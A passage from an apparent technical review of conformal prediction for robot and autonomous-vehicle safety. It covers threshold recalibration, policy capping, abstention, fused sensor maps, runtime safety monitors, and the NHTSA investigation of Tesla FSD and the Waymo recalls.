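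The second test put one quadcopter among five others, with 200 runs per update and κ = 0.6. The threshold started at 8 m, and the first measured threshold was about 1.31 m, so the rule set the next threshold to (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 m. By the fifth update the threshold was about 1 m, and the quadcopter made better progress towards its goal than with any of the other methods. The convergence theorem didn't apply because κ was above 1/3, but the threshold still shrank, as the algebra for a large starting threshold suggests.

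Coverage stayed above 90%, but the calculation doesn't guarantee 90% for all five neighbours together. The threshold was the largest of five, each set for 90% coverage of one neighbour, so the chance of an error on at least one neighbour can be as high as 50%.

The 2026 paper applies the same rule to errors in a model of the vehicle's own motion. One test used a maze with 17 round obstacles and ran 20 updates, each with 200 calibration runs and 500 test runs. With κ = 0.3, the threshold settled within about two updates. The table shows final coverage for a 90% target.

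| Method in the maze | Coverage | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity margin | 99.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrated without the margin | 87.2% | 100% |
| Calibrated once | 66.8% | 100% |

The margin restored coverage but prevented no collisions, because none had occurred without it. The quadcopter test also had no collisions under any of its four methods. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the shift was small because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves. A prediction region that misses an obstacle's true position causes a crash only if the vehicle was relying on that position being clear at that moment. The 2026 paper also tested an inverted pendulum, which did well with a single calibration, so some systems need no correction for their own actions.

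All these vehicles were simulated, and Binny and Dixit name tests on physical robots as future work.

### Where the sensitivity bounds come from

The guarantee depends on the values used for β and L. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a formula for β that multiplies the largest effects each time step can have on the next, so β grows exponentially with the length of the run. For their car and pedestrian, at distances above 0.8 units and over 50 steps, the formula gives a β of about 190. This bound allows a 1-unit change in the car's speed to displace the pedestrian by about 190 units. In the simulation, the car can't push the pedestrian more than 5 units off the predicted path over the whole run. With a bound that loose, κ would almost certainly exceed 1 and the simple rule would be unusable.

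They therefore suggest estimating both bounds. The team picks several thresholds, computes the plan for each, records the resulting paths, and takes the steepest change between any two of them. Under some assumptions about how densely the tests cover the range, this estimate is a valid upper bound with a stated confidence. Its chance of error adds to δ.

In a simulator, a team can easily have the same pedestrian meet the car twice, with the same intentions and random noise. On a street, each pedestrian meets the car once, so the team can compare only different people. The tests also have to include small thresholds, which are the ones that might be unsafe.

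A finite β may not exist. The method assumes that a small change in the plan has a small effect on other people. But a pedestrian at a kerb either crosses or waits, and a slight change in the car's speed can change that decision and move the pedestrian's path by several metres. The bound would have to allow for a shift that large at every change of plan, however small, so the robot could hardly ever reduce its threshold.

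### Limiting the departure from a trusted policy

A team that already has an acceptable policy can leave people's reactions unmodelled and limit how often the robot does things it seldom did before. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, develop this idea for policies that choose actions at random with known probabilities. (Prinster also led the work on the WATCH monitor.) If the trusted policy chooses action a in situation x with probability π₀(a | x) and the new one does so with probability π(a | x), the deployed policy chooses it with probability proportional to

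min(π(a | x), β·π₀(a | x)).

Here β caps the ratio of the two policies and is unrelated to the sensitivity bound above. A very small β reproduces the trusted policy, and a very large β leaves the new policy unchanged.

Suppose a robot's trusted policy overtakes a slow pedestrian 10% of the time and otherwise follows, and the new policy overtakes 60% of the time. Overtaking leads to a near miss in 20% of cases, and following in 1%. The risk of a near miss is then 2.9% under the trusted policy and 12.4% under the new one. With a cap of β = 2, the capped weights are 0.2 for overtaking and 0.4 for following, so the robot overtakes one time in three and the risk is 7.3%. If the team tolerates a risk of 7.5%, the cap can be at most about 2.

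In practice the team doesn't know these near-miss rates, so it estimates them from recorded runs of the trusted policy. It reweights the runs by the ratio between the capped policy and the trusted one, much as likelihood ratios correct for a covariate shift. The team starts with the smallest β and raises it, stopping before the estimated risk, with an allowance for the next, unseen action, exceeds the tolerance. It searches from the safe end because estimating every policy's risk and picking the boldest acceptable one would favour policies whose risk had been underestimated by chance.

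The result holds from the first deployment of each new policy, even if the policies have not reached a fixed point. The expected loss is at most the tolerance α plus a term that depends on how much the chosen β would change if one calibration example were replaced. If β changes by 1% on average and the tolerance is 5%, the expected loss is at most just under 6%. This bound applies to the average over situations and calibration sets, so a particular corridor may be riskier. The theorem also assumes exact weights, but after several updates these require too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them by treating all past policies as one mixture.

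The experiments don't involve deployed robots. In one, an algorithm chose which records to learn from in three datasets, including one on the kinematics of a robot arm, and the method kept the rate of forbidden choices at its 20% target. In another, a language model proposed sequences in a simplified version of molecular design. Without a cap on infeasible proposals, more than 80% soon became infeasible. The method controlled that rate, and performance improved slightly when the tolerance was above 60%. Infeasible proposals do little harm in that setting, but a robot near people would need a much smaller tolerance and correspondingly more data.

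Many of the planners in this section would also need changes before they could use the method. They compute a single best command, so a new planner may choose a command that the old one never chose, which makes the ratio of their probabilities for that command infinite. The method needs a trusted policy that tries a range of actions at random.

The method accounts for how people react to an overtaking robot, because the recorded near misses already include their reactions, but it doesn't account for changes in their habits. If nurses learn over several weeks that the robot always gives way, they may start stepping in front of it, and the same action in the same corridor then carries a different risk. New calibration runs would include this change, but reweighted runs from the old policy would not.

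## Abstaining, falling back and combining sensors

The corrections described so far need information that a deployed system may lack, such as new labels, a likelihood ratio or a bound on people's reactions. A system without that information can still decline to act on a doubtful prediction (*abstain*), switch to a safer behaviour such as slowing down or asking a person (*fall back*), or consult another sensor. Recent problems with Tesla and Waymo cars show how hard these steps are on public roads.

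### Two thresholds for one classifier

*Beyond Confidence* (Kumar, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step method that gives a classifier one threshold for its prediction regions and another for abstention. The score of a label is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to it, so an improbable label has a high score.

1. Set the conformal threshold from the calibration scores in the usual way.
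2. Choose the abstention threshold that maximises the share of unreliable predictions it rejects minus the share of reliable ones it rejects.
3. For a new input, return every label whose score is at or below the conformal threshold.
4. Abstain if the score exceeds the abstention threshold.

Suppose the two thresholds are 2.3 and 0.7, which correspond to probabilities of about 10% and 50%. For one camera image, the network gives 45% to "car", 40% to "van" and 12% to "bus". All three labels enter the prediction region, but none reaches 50%, so the system abstains.

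Kumar and colleagues set the abstention threshold on the scores of the true labels. A deployed classifier doesn't know the true label, so this example applies step 4 to the most probable label instead.

Step 2 also involves a choice about safety. A threshold that rejects 90% of unreliable predictions and 20% of reliable ones has a difference of 0.70 between the two rates. A stricter threshold that rejects 97% of unreliable predictions and 35% of reliable ones has a difference of 0.62, so the method selects the first. The stricter threshold might be better for a car near a school, because it accepts only 3% of unreliable predictions instead of 10%.

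### Abstention under simulated bad weather

Kumar and colleagues tested the method with a coverage target of 90% on two photograph collections, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet1K, and on ModelNet40, a set of 3D object shapes used in place of lidar data. They added artificial rain, fog, snow and motion blur at five levels of severity. The table shows how the results changed as the corruption grew.

| Data | Coverage | Abstention rate | Average labels per region |
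|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 92.3% to 77.2% under motion blur | 27% to 58% under motion blur | 1.9 to 6.8 |
| ImageNet1K | 90.0% to 91.1% under fog, lower under other corruptions | about 50% at the start, up to 63.4% under rain | 8.8 to 21.1 |
| ModelNet40 | above 84.5% throughout | about 14% under mild corruption, 46% in heavy rain | 1.2 to 2.3 |

The abstention rate generally rose with severity, as it should. The paper's abstract reports a rise from 13.5% to 63.4%, but the first figure is the lowest rate on ModelNet40 and the second is the highest on ImageNet1K. No single dataset showed a rise that large. The abstract also reports coverage above 90%, but coverage was lower on heavily blurred CIFAR-100 images. The conformal threshold came from calibration data, and adding a second threshold does not protect it against distribution shift.

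Abstention could still make the system safe if it removed the predictions that missed the true label. At the heaviest blur, 22.8% of the regions missed it, and the system abstained on 58% of the images. Coverage among the accepted 42% could therefore be anywhere from about 46%, if the system accepted all the misses, to 100%, if it abstained on all of them. Kumar and colleagues do not report coverage for the accepted images alone, so the benefit is unclear.

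The paper reports how well the abstention score separates inputs on which the system should abstain from those on which it shouldn't. It gives the chance that a randomly chosen input from the first group scores higher than one from the second. This was 0.995 for ImageNet1K in heavy rain, and between 0.84 and 0.93 for CIFAR-100 under heavy corruption. But the paper doesn't explain how inputs were sorted into the two groups. If every corrupted image counted as a reason to abstain, the measure would reward a system for rejecting images that it could still classify correctly.

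A team that wants a guarantee for accepted predictions can fix the abstention rule first, using separate data, and then calibrate only on the examples that the rule accepts. If the data distribution does not shift, the accepted examples are still exchangeable, so the 90% coverage guarantee applies to them. If the rule abstains on half the examples, the team must collect twice as many to calibrate on the same number.

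The rule in this study also depends on the network's own confidence, so a network that is confident on every input never abstains. One such network, in the network-traffic audit, classified every attack as harmless. Evidence from outside the network, such as another robot's readings, can help in such cases.

### Restoring coverage by pooling maps

*Finite-Sample Conformal Coverage Recovery via Fusion under Degraded Local Guarantees* (Mahajan, Raghavan and Johansson, 2026) studies a team of robots that map which parts of a floor are free and which are occupied. Each robot sees only part of the floor, and its readings are correlated, so its coverage may be below the target. The robots combine their conclusions without exchanging raw data. For d robots and a permitted error rate α, the method works as follows.

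1. Each robot gets an error budget of α/d. With five robots and α = 0.2, this is 4%.
2. Using separate labelled readings, each robot sets a rule for rejecting labels that wrongly rejects the true one at a rate ε within this budget.
3. For every location, and for each of the labels "free" and "occupied", the robot sends the number 1/ε if it rejects the label and 0 if it doesn't. It also sends 0 if it has no readings within 1 m of the location.
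4. The receiving robot averages these numbers, including its own, and rejects the label if the average is at least 1/α.

Suppose one robot rejects "occupied" for a location that the other four have never seen. With ε = 4%, that robot sends 25 and the others send 0. The average is 5, which meets the threshold of 1/0.2, so the team rejects the label. A robot can therefore decide alone about places that only it has visited.

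Each robot sends 1/ε for the true label with a probability of at most ε, so the expected value of its number is at most 1. The average of the five numbers also has an expected value of at most 1, whether or not the robots' errors are related. A non-negative quantity with a mean of at most 1 reaches 5 at most one time in five, so the team rejects the true label at most 20% of the time, and coverage is at least 80%.

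Mahajan and colleagues simulated five robots on a 30 m by 20 m floor. Each robot came within lidar range of 52% to 62% of the floor. The coverage target was 80%.

| Communication | Coverage | Test points with a single label | Test points without nearby data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot with two neighbours | 99.0% | 43.6% | 17.4% |
| Each robot with all the others | 97.6% | 84.8% | 1.7% |

Coverage was far above the target partly because a region that contains both labels always contains the true one. The first arrangement had higher coverage because its robots decided fewer points. One of them, whose neighbour worked at the opposite end of the floor, decided only 15.7% of the points.

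Two details make the result less impressive for navigation. Mahajan and colleagues note that about 5% of the floor is occupied. A map that labelled everything "free" would therefore be about 95% accurate while missing every wall. The team's decided points were 97% to 99% accurate, but this average doesn't show how often the team missed an obstacle. The labelled readings in step 2 also came from later in each run than the test readings. A live robot would have to use earlier readings, which might not reflect its current error rate.

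The method has an optional safeguard for robots that may exceed their stated error rates, which shrinks a robot's number where its map is uncertain. If the 25 in the example becomes 12.5, the average is only 2.5, and a second robot has to reject the label too. The safeguard restores the guarantee if error rates grow no faster than exponentially with the map's uncertainty and the team shrinks the numbers enough. In the simulation, stronger shrinking raised coverage towards 100% but reduced the share of decided points from 85% to zero.

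### When one cause affects every sensor

The proof allows the robots' errors to be related, but it requires each robot's stated error rate to be correct. If one robot's rate rises unnoticed from 4% to 20%, the five rates add up to 36%, and the team's guarantee falls from 80% to 64%. If a common cause such as fog raises all five rates to 20%, they add up to 100%, and the guarantee falls to zero.

A shared cause also weakens the more familiar kind of redundancy, in which a car brakes if either of two sensors detects an obstacle. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of obstacles. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same obstacle 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose that misses happen only in fog, which is present 5% of the time, and that each sensor then misses 20% of obstacles independently of the other. Each sensor still misses 1% overall, but both miss the same obstacle 1 time in 500,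 which is 20 times as often.

A second camera does little against glare that blinds the first. A different kind of sensor can help more. In fog, for example, radar keeps most of its signal while lidar loses much of its signal. Before relying on two sensors, a team should measure how often both fail in the same conditions, because their separate error rates don't show this.

### Predicting danger instead of unfamiliarity

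Unfamiliar inputs can be harmless, like the light mist mentioned earlier, so a robot does not need to abstain on all of them. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, show this with a simulated cart that balances a pole. They changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many settings, the cart moved in ways very unlike its training data, but the controller kept the pole upright.

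Their *runtime safety monitor* therefore predicts whether a system is about to break a stated safety rule. Like the runtime verification described earlier, it predicts a safety margin, subtracts a threshold and raises an alarm if the result is negative. For a car, the margin is the smallest distance to any obstacle over the next five steps, minus the distance the rule requires. The monitor also adapts to new conditions in two ways.

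1. After the five steps, it compares the predicted margin with the actual one and updates the threshold by the adaptive rule of Gibbs and Candès.
2. It saves the cases with large errors, groups similar ones together, and trains a new predictor for each group. In later use, it chooses the predictor whose group best matches the car's recent movements.

The new predictors are there to limit false alarms, because more accurate predictions need a smaller threshold.

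Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on two simulated cars. One used 21 lidar rays to drive along a hallway, and they removed some of the rays or added noise. The other drove on a track with up to five other vehicles, after training with only one. With five lidar rays missing, a monitor using only the predictions caught 48% of the violations. An ordinary conformal threshold raised this to 56%, while a robust one lowered it to 45%. The robust threshold should have been at least as conservative as the ordinary one, but the results varied widely between trials. The full method caught the largest share of violations in nearly all the tests.

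These tests used a step size of 0.005 and a coverage target of 90%. With those settings, the adaptive rule's long-run guarantee allows coverage over T steps to fall short of the target by up to 21/T. The hallway runs lasted at most 200 steps, so the allowed shortfall is more than 10 percentage points if the threshold starts afresh in each run. Even the best alarm comes only five steps before the violation.

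For a sensing system, the main limitation is the assumption that the monitor has error-free information about the map, the car's state and every obstacle. Lin and colleagues assume this to separate safety monitoring from object detection, but the two are hard to separate on a real road. If the cameras lose track of the car ahead, a monitor that relies on them computes the margin only to the obstacles still tracked and may raise no alarm.

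### Tesla: detecting impaired cameras

Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system, relies on cameras and a supervising driver. When Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras are impaired. The driver is the fallback, so the software has to warn early enough for the driver to take over.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust since October 2024. Its opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), described the problem as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's 2026 document of the same title describes the problem more narrowly, as a failure to detect the impaired state and warn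 the driver.

The file lists nine crashes, including one fatal crash, and six more incidents that the agency plans to analyse. In the crashes the agency has reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

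At 100 km/h, a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to take over and then brakes at 7 m/s² stops after about 125 m. If dust limits the view to 50 m, a warning issued when an obstacle appears comes too late, so the system has to respond to the loss of visibility itself. To stop within 50 m, the car would already have to be travelling at no more than about 50 km/h.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In the document that closed the preliminary stage of the investigation, NHTSA also mentions Tesla's April 2025 statement that a new way of processing camera signals eliminates the effect of glare. As of March 2026, the agency did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

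We cannot tell from these numbers how often the software fails, because nobody has published how many times it encountered glare or fog and warned in time. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have caused crashes to go unreported. On 2 July 2026, the agency requested some of the missing evidence in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked for the monthly mileage in each driving mode, the distance at which the system can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and a description of any conditions that the system cannot recognise. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction, how soon it then alerts the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages.

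An alert also has to get the driver's attention. According to Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*, a Romanian press report, the regulator asked why Tesla had changed its degraded-vision warning from red to yellow and removed the sound. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* notes that an engineering analysis is often the last stage before a recall, but by early October 2026 there was no news of a recall or of the case being closed.

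NHTSA's documents do not mention conformal prediction, and neither Tesla nor Waymo is publicly known to use it in the systems discussed here. The cases illustrate the conditions that conformal prediction would have to handle, but they are not evidence that it failed.

### Waymo: flooded roads and a blackout

In May 2026 Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, recalled 3,791 vehicles because of how they behaved on flooded roads. The cars detected the water but responded inadequately, so this case, unlike the Tesla investigation, concerns what happened after detection.

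Better coverage for the detector would not fix that kind of fault. A car that correctly detects standing water every time, but is programmed only to slow down, will still drive into it. To respond safely, the car must either determine that the water is shallow enough or stop before reaching it. A prediction region for the depth could support that decision, but only if the planner treats a region that includes dangerous depths as a reason to stop.

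Stopping isn't always safe either, because a car that stops in a motorway lane in fog may be hit from behind. The team therefore needs to test each fallback in the conditions that trigger it and at the speeds the car is likely to be travelling.

In the third case, a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars requested human confirmation at the same time. As in the earlier example of a fleet in a storm, the cars all rely on the same staff.

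Falling back on remote operators can fail when many cars need help at once. Suppose 300 cars share ten operators, and each request takes 20 seconds, so the operators can answer 30 a minute. On a normal day each car asks for help about every 15 minutes, which makes a manageable 20 requests a minute. When the traffic lights fail, each car needs help after every three minutes of driving. The operators need ten minutes to serve all 300 cars once, so each car drives for three minutes and waits for seven. About 210 cars are then stopped at any moment, and they may block the streets for each other and for other traffic.

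All the requests in this example could be justified, and every car's uncertainty estimate could be accurate. A simulated blackout across the whole fleet would reveal the problem, but testing one car at a time would not, because each request would get an answer within seconds.

More staff would shorten the queue, but they would have little to do on normal days. The fleet operator can also reduce the need for help by giving each car a fallback it can carry out alone, such as treating a dark traffic light as an all-way stop. The cars would then need help from staff only at junctions where that rule isn't enough.
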